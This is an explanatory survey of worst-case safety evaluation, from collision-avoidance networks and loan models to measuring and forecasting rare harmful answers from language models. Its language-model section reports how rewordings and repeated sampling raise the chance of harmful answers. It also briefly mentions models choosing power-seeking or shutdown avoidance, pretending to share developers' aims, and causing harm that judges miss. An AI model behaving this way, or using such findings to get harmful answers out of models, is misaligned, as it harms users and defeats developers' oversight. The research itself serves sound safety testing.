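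Each of the ten properties concerns one advisory at one moment, but a correct advisory can come too late. In the region of property 3, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises, and that counts as a near mid-air collision.

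*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety guarantee must account for the aircraft's motion. Each advisory changes the drone's course, which changes the inputs for the next advisory, in what engineers call a closed loop. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the aim as proving that the system can't reach any unsafe state within a given time.

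Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove this for the 45 networks under favourable assumptions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows every advisory immediately. Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt used about 1.27 million groups.
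2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the second case, an encounter that starts normally ends in a collision.

To limit the number of states, Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. When they find a collision, they replay it on the original networks without rounding. The first attempt usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided in the replay.

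In one case, a slow drone began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range but could not get out of the way. In another, a faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path. The system then ordered a turn that took the drone back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version is safe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million groups. It does not apply to the original networks, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. At 964 feet per second, just below this range, they found a collision when using the original networks.

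Random simulation alone might have misled a tester into concluding that only slow drones were at risk. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at the same altitude and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. The drone was flying no faster than 452 feet per second in any of these collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882. Another 150 million encounters, between aircraft at different altitudes that were losing vertical separation, produced about 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million. The drone never exceeded 343 feet per second in these collisions, whereas the collision at 964 feet per second was of the same kind.

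A small single-step error is not enough to make encounters safe. The table has no error, since it is the reference function, but it still led to 1.47 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters in Julian and colleagues' simulations with noisy sensors. Bak and Tran did not replay their collisions with the table, so the table might have caused some of them too.

A small error is also not necessary for safety. The final networks had a collision rate of 1.45 per 10,000, about the same as the table's, although their scores and some of their advisories differed from the table's. The system can correct a wrong advisory after one second. If it omits a weak turn for that second, the drone's heading is off by 1.5 degrees, which rarely matters when the intruder is miles away.

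A bound of ε on the score error could still form part of a safety proof. At every step, a verifier could allow any advisory that the table scores within 2ε of the best, and check whether any sequence of them leads to a collision. If none does, the networks are safe under the same assumptions about the aircraft. The proof would fail, however small ε was, if following the table itself could lead to a collision.

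### Searching for harm

For ACAS Xu, the quantity to maximise is the harm over a whole encounter, such as how far inside the 500-foot limit the two aircraft come. The domain then consists of encounters instead of single inputs, and it must be restricted because, as Bak and Tran point out, no system can protect a drone from a faster intruder that is trying to hit it. They assume that the intruder flies straight, which leaves only encounters that a good system should be able to handle.

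The definition of harm also matters. Engineers usually compare the number of simulated collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions can do well on this measure even if it causes some others, as in the encounter with the intruder behind the drone. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which studies similar networks, also warns that a wrong advisory can send an aircraft towards the intruder. To rule out such collisions, an engineer has to search specifically for ones that would not have happened without the system.

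Many of the collisions were near the edge of the domain. In the simulations at equal altitude, the drones that collided had an average speed of 133 feet per second, close to the minimum of 100. But the boundary between two advisories can run through the middle of the domain, wherever their scores are tied for best. Katz and colleagues tested how close five arbitrary inputs were to such a boundary. At two of them, changing each input quantity by at most 0.05 could change the advisory (the training data had been scaled so that each quantity had a range of 1). At the other three, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advisory.

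In one of the collisions Bak and Tran found, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact. At that moment, the intruder was crossing directly behind the drone, where the angle given to the network jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. The two angles describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. A tester who checked each end separately could miss the fault, because it appears only when an encounter crosses from one end to the other.

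## Loan decisions: measuring the largest departure from a trusted model

Lenders have no equivalent of the ACAS Xu table, which holds a trusted score for every input. They don't know the correct probability that an applicant will repay, and they never learn whether the people they turned away would have repaid. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) proposes finding the input where a new model differs most from one that experts already accept as safe.

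### Maximum deviation

Let f be the new model, f₀ the trusted one and C the input domain, which Wei and colleagues call the certification set. Then

maximum deviation = max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C,

where D measures the difference between two outputs. In the loan examples, both models output a probability and D is the absolute difference. The maximum deviation is then the worst-case error with the trusted model as the reference function.

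The trusted model can be an industry standard such as the FICO credit score, a small model that experts have checked, or an older version with a long record of use. American regulators already accept a similar argument for medical devices. A manufacturer that changes an approved device can show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the old one instead of seeking a new approval.

C should contain every input the model might conceivably receive, however rare. For a medical model, that includes a body temperature of 27 °C. For loans, Wei and colleagues draw a box around each applicant in a set of real applicants. Numerical inputs can move by up to r standard deviations in either direction. Categories, such as the purpose of the loan, stay fixed while r is below 1 and can take any value above 1. With r = 0, C contains only the real applicants, and with r infinite it is the whole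 input space. The data determine where the boxes are, but a common type of applicant counts no more than a rare one.

### A two-split tree and a linear score

Suppose a trusted decision tree uses d, the percentage of an applicant's income that goes on debt payments, and v, the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The tree gives an approval probability of 0.2 if d is above 50. Otherwise it gives 0.9 if v is at most 80 and 0.6 if v is higher. The new model is the linear score 1 − 0.008d − 0.004v, and the domain covers d from 0 to 60 and v from 20 to 100.

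The tree is constant on each of its three regions, called leaves. The linear score falls as d or v rises, so two evaluations per leaf, one with both at their lowest and one with both at their highest, are enough to find the largest difference between the two models. Each pair in brackets below is (d, v).

| Leaf | Tree | Highest score | Lowest score | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≤ 50, v ≤ 80 | 0.9 | 0.92 at (0, 20) | 0.28 at (50, 80) | 0.62 |
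| d ≤ 50, v > 80 | 0.6 | 0.68 at (0, 80) | 0.20 at (50, 100) | 0.40 |
| d > 50 | 0.2 | 0.52 at (50, 20) | 0.12 at (60, 100) | 0.32 |

The maximum deviation is 0.62, for an applicant who barely meets both of the tree's limits. This applicant is at the corner of a leaf but well inside the domain. For applicants spread evenly over the domain, the average difference is 0.24.

Suppose instead that the lender checks only one past applicant, with d = 30 and v = 60. The deviation for this applicant is 0.38. The largest deviation rises to 0.50 when the domain includes everyone within 10 points of this applicant on both measures, and to 0.62 within 20 points. Widening the domain further does not change it.

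### Exact answers and bounds

If both models are decision trees, their outputs are constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. The exact maximum deviation is the largest difference between the two outputs among the overlaps that contain points in C. Trees with 8 and 50 leaves have at most 400 overlaps to check.

An additive model applies a separate function to each input, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. On each leaf of a trusted tree, the deviation is largest where this sum is highest or lowest. If C is a box, a program can maximize or minimize the sum one input at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A tree with eight leaves requires 16 of these calculations, two per leaf, and the answer is again exact. The linear score above is the simplest case. If C is neither a box nor a union of boxes, the same calculation on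 the smallest box containing C still gives an upper bound on the deviation.

A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. To find its largest deviation, a program has to choose one leaf from each tree so that a single input can reach them all. Ten trees with 50 leaves each allow up to 10¹⁷ choices. The worst leaves of the individual trees often cannot be combined because, as *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) explains, an input that does the most harm in one tree may do none in another.

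Wei and colleagues' search adds one leaf at a time. For each tree it has not yet reached, it takes the most harmful leaf that overlaps those already chosen, without checking whether the leaves taken this way overlap one another. This gives an upper bound on the deviation however the remaining leaves are chosen, and the search uses that bound to discard branches, as the solver for power grids did. The search gives the exact largest deviation if it finishes, or a lower and an upper bound if it reaches Wei and colleagues' two-hour limit.

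Checking whether small changes to an input can alter an ensemble's decision is also hard in general. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* avoids this difficulty by training forests that can be checked in polynomial time, because different trees split on the same feature at well-separated thresholds. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) does the same for ensembles that add up their trees' scores.

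For other models, Wei and colleagues turn to bandit algorithms, which choose each new query in the light of earlier results. They assume that an interpretable model divides the domain into a few pieces and has a limited slope on each. If both models are like this, the search can divide its queries among the overlaps of their pieces. With π overlaps, q queries and d inputs, the gap between the true maximum and the largest deviation found shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

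(π/q)^(1/(d+2)).

Halving this guarantee takes 16 times as many queries with two inputs and 4,096 times as many with ten. Because the formula's constant is not specified, it shows how fast the guarantee improves but does not give a certified bound. The deviation found is the largest among the points sampled. If either model is a black box, even the faster rate no longer applies.

### Mortgages, incomes and consumer loans

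Wei and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each time with an eight-leaf decision tree as the trusted model. The first dataset was a sample of American mortgage applications from 2018. The tree's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on approved and denied applications, was 70.9%. An additive model reached 72.0% on the same task, so a lender who looked only at averages would see a slight improvement.

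The largest deviations were of two kinds. In one, the additive model's prediction exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt payments were more than 52% of their income but who had requested a preapproval. The tree gave these applicants a low chance of approval because of their debts, while the additive model weighted the preapproval request heavily in their favour. An expert might decide that the tree was right and the additive model needed correcting.

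In the other direction, with r up to 0.8, the largest deviations were all in one leaf, where the tree gave every applicant a probability of 0.652. Among the real applicants, the largest deviation was for someone who earned $77,000 and wanted to borrow 95% of the value of a $415,000 property. With r = 0.1, the largest was for someone who earned at most $28,500 and wanted to borrow slightly more than the full value of a $120,000 property. At r = 0.4, this applicant's debt payments also reached 52% of income, the edge of the leaf. The additive model gave such applicants a much lower probability than the tree did, and Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the additive model's answer.

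For the additive mortgage model, the maximum deviation was higher with any positive r than on the real applicants alone. It jumped to the maximum for the whole input space when r passed 1 and categories could change. For decision trees, the maximum deviation did not change with r, presumably because some real applicant was already in the worst pair of overlapping leaves.

The second dataset came from a census, and the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The search found an apparent fault in the additive model, whose score dips for people who report capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, although such people usually have high incomes. For r up to 0.6, the worst inputs had capital losses of at most $78. They fell within the dip only from r = 0.8, so a search restricted to the real people in the test set would have found worst inputs outside it.

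The census results also show that accuracy can reveal little about extreme behaviour. Nine logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, all had an accuracy of 85.2% or 85.3%. The total size of their weights ranged from 12.9 to 79.1, and models with larger weights generally had a larger maximum deviation. By contrast, decision trees with nine or ten leaves deviated from the trusted tree by at most 0.114.

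For random forests on the same data, the upper bound fell as the number of trees grew. Wei and colleagues think averaging over more trees may make a forest smoother. But good lower bounds also became harder to find, so the true maximum may not have fallen.

The third dataset held 2.26 million consumer loans from Lending Club. A logistic regression and an additive model were almost equally accurate, at 80.0% and 79.8%, but the additive model's maximum deviation was much lower. The table shows the inputs that gave each model its lowest score in the leaf where the deviation was usually largest. Where the table gives a range, every value in it produces the same score.

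| r | Logistic regression: debt ratio | Logistic regression: annual income | Additive model: debt ratio | Additive model: annual income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 505% | $1,700 | 46.4% | $35,000 |
| 0.4 | 884% | $100 | 27.8–30.4% | $100–38,001 |
| 1.001 | 891% | $100 | 27.8–35.3% | $935–38,001 |
| Infinite | 999% | $100 | 27.8–999% | $100–38,001 |

The logistic regression's score keeps falling as the debt ratio rises, so its worst applicant is always the most extreme one allowed. The additive model treats all debt ratios above 27.8% alike, so some of its worst applicants are quite ordinary. Extreme inputs can be real, as in the first row, where the applicant with a debt ratio of 505% comes from the test data.

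### Whether the reference deserves trust

The trusted tree for the Lending Club data was 79.8% accurate, no better than predicting that everyone would repay. It ranked applicants better than chance, but a small deviation from such a model would still be weak evidence of safety. In the mortgage study, the models learned to predict whether a lender had approved an application, so agreement between them does not show that the loans were sound.

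If the trusted model's error is at most e, the new model's error is at most e plus the maximum deviation between the two. Without a limit on e, both models could share an error that comparing them would not reveal. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compares language models on programming tasks, also treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness because models share training data. It treats disagreement as a reason to check a case, without assuming that either model is wrong.

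A tree can also cause large deviations itself. In the worked example, its output drops from 0.9 to 0.2 as the debt ratio passes 50% for loans of up to 80% of the property's value. As with the jump in the ACAS Xu table, any continuous score must be off by at least half the drop, or 0.35, so more than half of the 0.62 would remain however well a lender designed the score.

Wei and colleagues accept that a large deviation may mean the new model is better. They call it "overly simplistic" to choose models by minimising the maximum deviation, and they consider the inputs where it occurs as important as its size. They leave the choice of reference model to practitioners and experts, who may want to use more than one. Wei and colleagues also warn that a developer could choose a reference that hides a model's faults, and recommend documenting the choice openly.

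Maximum deviation is therefore a good way to find cases for an expert to review, but it is a poor criterion for approving a model. In the worked example, a limit of 0.3 would reject every continuous score, including one that predicted repayment perfectly.

### Impossible applicants

Boxes are easy to search but can contain inputs describing people who could not exist. In the census study, some of the worst inputs described a female husband, which the dataset's definitions rule out. Grid engineers face the same problem with combinations of loads that never occur. Wei and colleagues say they chose a worst-case measure because harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody anticipated. They would exclude impossible inputs but keep improbable ones, though they leave the method for doing so to future work. They concede that their measure may be more conservative than necessary.

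Some impossible combinations are easy to remove. A lender could calculate the maximum separately for male husbands and for female wives, since each group is still a box, and take the larger result. This would probably change little in the census study, because the impossible combinations contributed much less to the deviation than the six most important inputs did. Numerical relationships are harder. Formulas link a loan's interest rate, its instalments, and the borrower's income and debt ratio, and Wei and colleagues could not tell whether their worst Lending Club applicants satisfied those formulas.

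### Comparing two neural networks, and comparisons weighted by data

Wei and colleagues also left neural networks to future work, saying that existing verifiers effectively compare a single network with a constant. Programs for comparing two networks did exist. *ReluDiff* (2020) explains that computing each network's output range separately is not enough, because if two identical networks each produce outputs between 0 and 1, the ranges alone allow a difference of 1. It instead tracks the difference between the networks from layer to layer. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the resulting bounds on that difference.

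Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use this approach when a developer shrinks a validated network by removing weights. Their program tries to prove that the outputs of the old and new networks differ by less than a set tolerance on every input in a domain. On networks for classifying particle collisions, it typically ran more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. But tracking the differences did not help prove that both networks always choose the same class, so Teuber and colleagues also propose a weaker condition based on the network's confidence. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, still describe the wider problem of relating several network outputs as much underexplored.

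Maximum deviation appears to have drawn no published criticism by name, but later methods for comparing models have often returned to weighting differences by the data. *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023), co-written by three of the originators of maximum deviation, uses short rules to describe where two models make different decisions, and judges those rules by their average accuracy on sampled inputs. *Heavy Sets with Applications to Interpretable Machine Learning Diagnostics* looks for a simple region where the total or average mismatch over the data is largest. Both methods can direct an expert to a group of real applicants, but neither bounds how far the models can differ on an applicant unlike those in the data.

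Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, asks whether an updated model is worse on average than the old one. Inputs on which the two models agree cannot affect the answer, so only disagreements need checking against the correct outcome. In tests, this took a median of 327 checks, compared with 2,906 for inputs chosen uniformly. If the models disagree on 0.1% of applicants, we know without any checks that the new one's error rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher. But that 0.1% may include the applicants with the largest deviations from the old model. Checking them is also harder for a lender than it was in Balachandran's tests, because an applicant whom the old model refused has no repayment record.

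## Language models: rare harmful answers and the limits of a worst case

A lender represents each loan applicant as a short list of numbers and categories, so it can set a range of realistic values and search that range for the worst case. A language model, a program that continues a text one piece at a time, accepts any text, and nobody has found a useful way to set a similar range for it. The same prompt can also produce a refusal on one try and dangerous instructions on the next. Testers learn almost nothing from the strict worst case, so they try to measure how often harmful answers occur.

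### Why the strict worst case is uninformative

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns each score s into a probability proportional to eˢ. Since eˢ is never zero, every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every possible answer, including every harmful one, has a probability above zero. If the error is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the worst-case error is 1 for every prompt, however well the developer has trained the model.

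Developers can rule out some answers by restricting each step to the K most likely tokens, or by always taking the single most likely one (greedy decoding). But proving that no harmful answer remains would require checking far too many texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one prompt has 10⁶⁴⁰ possible answers of 128 tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) states that the probability of harm is "rarely exactly zero", even in models trained to be safe. Greedy decoding leaves one answer per prompt, but the number of possible prompts is just as vast. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) treats isolated failures as inevitable in input spaces of this size.

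A more useful quantity is the harm rate of a prompt, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it is harmful. Harm rates differ between models and between prompts. The highest harm rate over all prompts would be a meaningful worst case, but nobody can calculate it, and the methods that help with other kinds of models do not apply to language models.

Those methods, such as Lipschitz constants and trimmed load ranges, rely on distances between inputs. We can define a distance between prompts, such as the number of characters that differ or the similarity of their meanings, but there is no known limit on how much the harm rate can change over a short distance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without asking it to make them more effective. For a request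 about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester who had checked the original would have learned little about the prompts closest to it, and a set of prompts has no recognisable edge to test instead.

### One answer and ten thousand answers

Angell and colleagues also measured how much a test misses when it checks only one answer per request. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, without any wording designed to trick the model. They gave each request to five small open models trained to refuse such requests, recorded the greedy answer, and then sampled 10,000 random answers. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers graded 0.75 or higher as harmful.

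| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests with 1,000 samples each. A developer who chose between them on a small test could therefore have picked the model that fails on more requests when sampled many times.

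The last column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with a harm rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, and with unlimited sampling every figure in the column would approach 100%. Comparisons between models therefore only make sense for a stated number of samples. Part of the increase between the two columns may also come from the switch from greedy to random choice of tokens.

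Mistakes by the judge matter more as the number of samples grows. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer even for a model that never gave one. The 17.9% result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, at most about one in 50,000 answers if they were equally likely on every request. But the judge could make more mistakes on another model's answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

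### A million queries a day

Suppose each query to a model has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, independently of the others, and users send a million queries a day. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day. The chance of a day without any is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%,

so the chance of at least one is 63%. Over a week it is 99.9%, and over a year the expected number is 365. Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote, but they treat the chance of at least one harmful answer as roughly equal to the expected number. That approximation works only when the expected number is well below one.

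If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 random queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million queries without a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safety training, that fails thousands of times during an evaluation but works after a million attempts in real use.

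The average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across queries. Every query might have a harm rate of one in a million, or one query in 10,000 might have a harm rate of 1% and the rest none. Both give one harmful answer a day. In the first case, someone who wants a harmful answer has to send about three million queries for a 95% chance of getting one. In the second, someone who has found one of the risky queries only has to repeat it about 300 times for the same chance. A tester needs the harm rates of individual queries to tell these cases apart.

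### Estimating a harm rate by importance sampling

Measuring a harm rate of one in 10,000 directly takes tens of thousands of answers per query. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing the answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference. Let P(y) be the probability of an answer y under the model being tested and Q(y) its probability under the comparison model. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. For k answers drawn from the comparison model, the estimate is

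harm rate ≈ (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ).

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the tested model's answers is harmful, compared with one in ten of the comparison model's, and that each harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the comparison model. Among 1,000 answers from the comparison model, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 0.001 of an answer, so they add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in 10,000, which is the true rate. The typical error of this estimate is about 9% of its value. With 1,000 answers from the tested model itself, there is a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer, and it would take about 1.1 million answers to reduce the typical error to 9%.

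In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller, because the ratio P/Q varies from one harmful answer to another. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. If the comparison model can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can, the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true harm rate. A single estimate can still be far off if the comparison model seldom produces a kind of harmful answer that is more common in the tested model. Most runs will then miss that kind of answer and give too low a figure, while an occasional run will give one that is much too high.

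Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 direct samples per query. This check is weak for rare harms, since 10 harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any harm rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. For one request, they estimated a harm rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which is too low for any feasible amount of direct sampling to confirm. When they sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, they got harmful answers after fewer tries.

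The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models. It estimates how often the judge labels an answer harmful, so if the judge misses one kind of harm, more samples will not correct the estimate. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that a judge fails to detect.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, had already worked on the same estimation problem, comparing importance sampling with other estimators in a simplified setting where the rare event is a single token. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents such estimates as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including that of a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri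 describe a later method that needs up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling and outperformed importance sampling on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. They took requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 tries and predicted which would produce at least one in 100,000 tries. They scored the method on how well it ranked the requests, so the score does not show that the estimated rates are accurate.

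### Forecasting the riskiest of many queries

Importance sampling gives the harm rate of a query that the tester already has. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know about queries that nobody has sent yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the highest harm rate among many new queries from the harm rates of a much smaller sample:

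1. Estimate the harm rate p of each test query.
2. Convert each harm rate into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note, for each, what share of the test queries scored at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score, and extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest of n new queries.

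The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the forecast curve gives a highest harm rate of 10⁻⁸ for 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ for 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000, for 10,000 queries and about 4 in 10,000 for 100,000 queries. This last rate is hundreds of times as high as one in a million, even if no query in the evaluation had a harm rate above that level.

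Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

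The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one power of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was always below 0.02. But a developer who relies on a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the large misses.

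In most of these tests, the "harm rate" was the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling. Models can express the same information in many ways, so this figure can be far below the true harm rate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. The forecasts of the highest rate were off by 0.17 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

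The same method can predict behaviour that no user is trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They forecast the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. A developer would most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test sample had pushed that probability above one half. In those cases the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, so the method had only a small advantage.

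All these forecasts assume that the new queries come from the same source as the test queries. The simulated attackers did not learn from their failures, though real attackers can. The experiments also covered deployments only up to 1,000 times the size of the test sample. Companies now handle billions of queries a day, and nobody has checked whether the forecasts hold at that scale.

### What probabilistic certificates prove

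A forecast can be wrong without any warning. Nazeri and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the harm rate of a single prompt. Their program treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token:

1. Start with an empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Choose a promising partial answer and extend it with each of the K likeliest next tokens, multiplying the probabilities along the way.
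3. If a checker labels an extended answer harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The total is a valid lower bound because the harmful branches do not overlap and the model could produce each of them. A rule of thumb guides the choice in step 2. If the rule guides the search badly, the bound will be low but still correct.

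In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked the small model Llama 3.2 3B about the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and fairly cautious sampling settings, the search proved that the harm rate was at least 1.3 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found nothing harmful, which gave a standard statistical interval of 0 to 10% for the harm rate. The top of that interval is about 75,000 times the proven lower bound.

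The search found a weakness, but it cannot show that a model is safe, because its total, like a sampled maximum, can only understate the danger. The proof of a weakness also depends on the checker. In three of the experiments, the checker counted any answer containing one of three listed terms as harmful, so it would also have counted a warning that mentioned one.

Chaudhary and colleagues certify average behaviour over many prompts. Their programming language, Lumos, lets a tester specify how to generate random prompts. To test conversations, for example, the tester draws a graph connecting questions with similar meanings, and the program follows random paths through it to produce series of related questions. Lumos runs many independent conversations, has a judge mark each as safe or unsafe, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval. This interval contains every failure rate under which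 the observed number of unsafe conversations would not be surprisingly high or low. With 95% confidence, it includes the true rate for prompts generated this way.

They found that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenarios with a right turn in the rain. Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when the prompts were designed to extract it. For the second result, they used random prompts and a separate program that bounds the probability of a leak over all the model's possible answers to each prompt.

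These tests needed few samples because the failure rates were high. By the rule of three, certifying a very low rate takes far more samples. Chaudhary and colleagues describe statistical certification as "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments", but the guarantee holds in deployment only if the tester's program generates prompts much as real users do.

| Work | Prompts covered | Result |
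|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | One request at a time | Estimated harm rate |
| Jones and colleagues | New queries from the same source as the test queries | Forecast of the highest harm rate |
| Nazeri and colleagues | One fixed prompt | Proven lower bound on the harm rate |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Random prompts from a tester's program | Interval for the average failure rate, with stated confidence |

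### The case for the mean

A worst case over all prompts may be infeasible to certify, but the mean harm per query may be a better safety measure anyway. Suppose queries come from a known distribution, and each causes some amount of harm, usually zero. The expected total harm is the number of queries times this mean, so a developer who wants to prevent as much harm as possible should reduce the mean.

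When harmful answers occur independently, the actual total is usually close to the expected total. In the example with a million queries a day, the expected number of harmful answers in a year is 365, with a standard deviation of about 19. An insurer could use these figures to set a price.

Concentrating on the worst prompt could waste effort. Suppose a model receives a million queries a day, and one prompt always produces a harmful answer but users send it only once in ten billion queries. Fixing the model's answer to that prompt would prevent one harmful answer about every 27 years. Halving a general failure rate of one in a million would prevent one every two days, although the worst case would stay the same.

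*Low stakes alignment*, an essay on training AI systems, states that such reasoning is enough if each decision matters little and nothing irreversible can happen quickly. Developers can then train a model on the decisions that arise in practice and concentrate on average performance. When the model starts to behave badly, they collect more data and correct it before serious damage occurs. These conditions are demanding because they require that no AI system anywhere can quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from people.

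The mean must also weight failures by severity. If a model gives a rude answer once in 1,000 queries and helps with a deadly attack once in a billion, rude answers will account for almost all of its unweighted failure rate.

### Where the mean fails

People who want harmful answers choose their prompts. An attacker who tries all 25 rewordings of the request about xenophobia can keep using the one with a harm rate of 19%, regardless of the average rate over ordinary queries. The same prompt will usually work for other people too, because they use the same model. The relevant measure against such attackers is therefore the highest harm rate they can find with the effort they are willing to make. The Go researchers measured something similar when they reported both how often an opponent beat KataGo and how much computation it took to train that opponent.

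The mix of queries also changes over time. Suppose ordinary queries have a harm rate of one in a million and medical queries have a harm rate of 1%. If one query in 100,000 is medical, the mean harm rate is 1.1 in a million. If the model becomes popular with patients and the share rises to one in 1,000, the mean rises tenfold, although the model has not changed. A certificate based on the old mix would be out of date, but a limit on the harm rate of each type of query would still hold.

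Correlation between failures does not change the average number of harmful answers per day, but it makes that average a poor guide to any particular day. If a faulty update causes 1,000 harmful answers on one day in 1,000 and there are none on other days, the average is one a day. If failures were independent with the same average, a response team that can handle five incidents a day would cope on more than 99.9% of days. With the faulty update, all the harm would arrive on a day when the team was overwhelmed. Millions of people may use the same version of a model, so a single fault can affect many of them at once.

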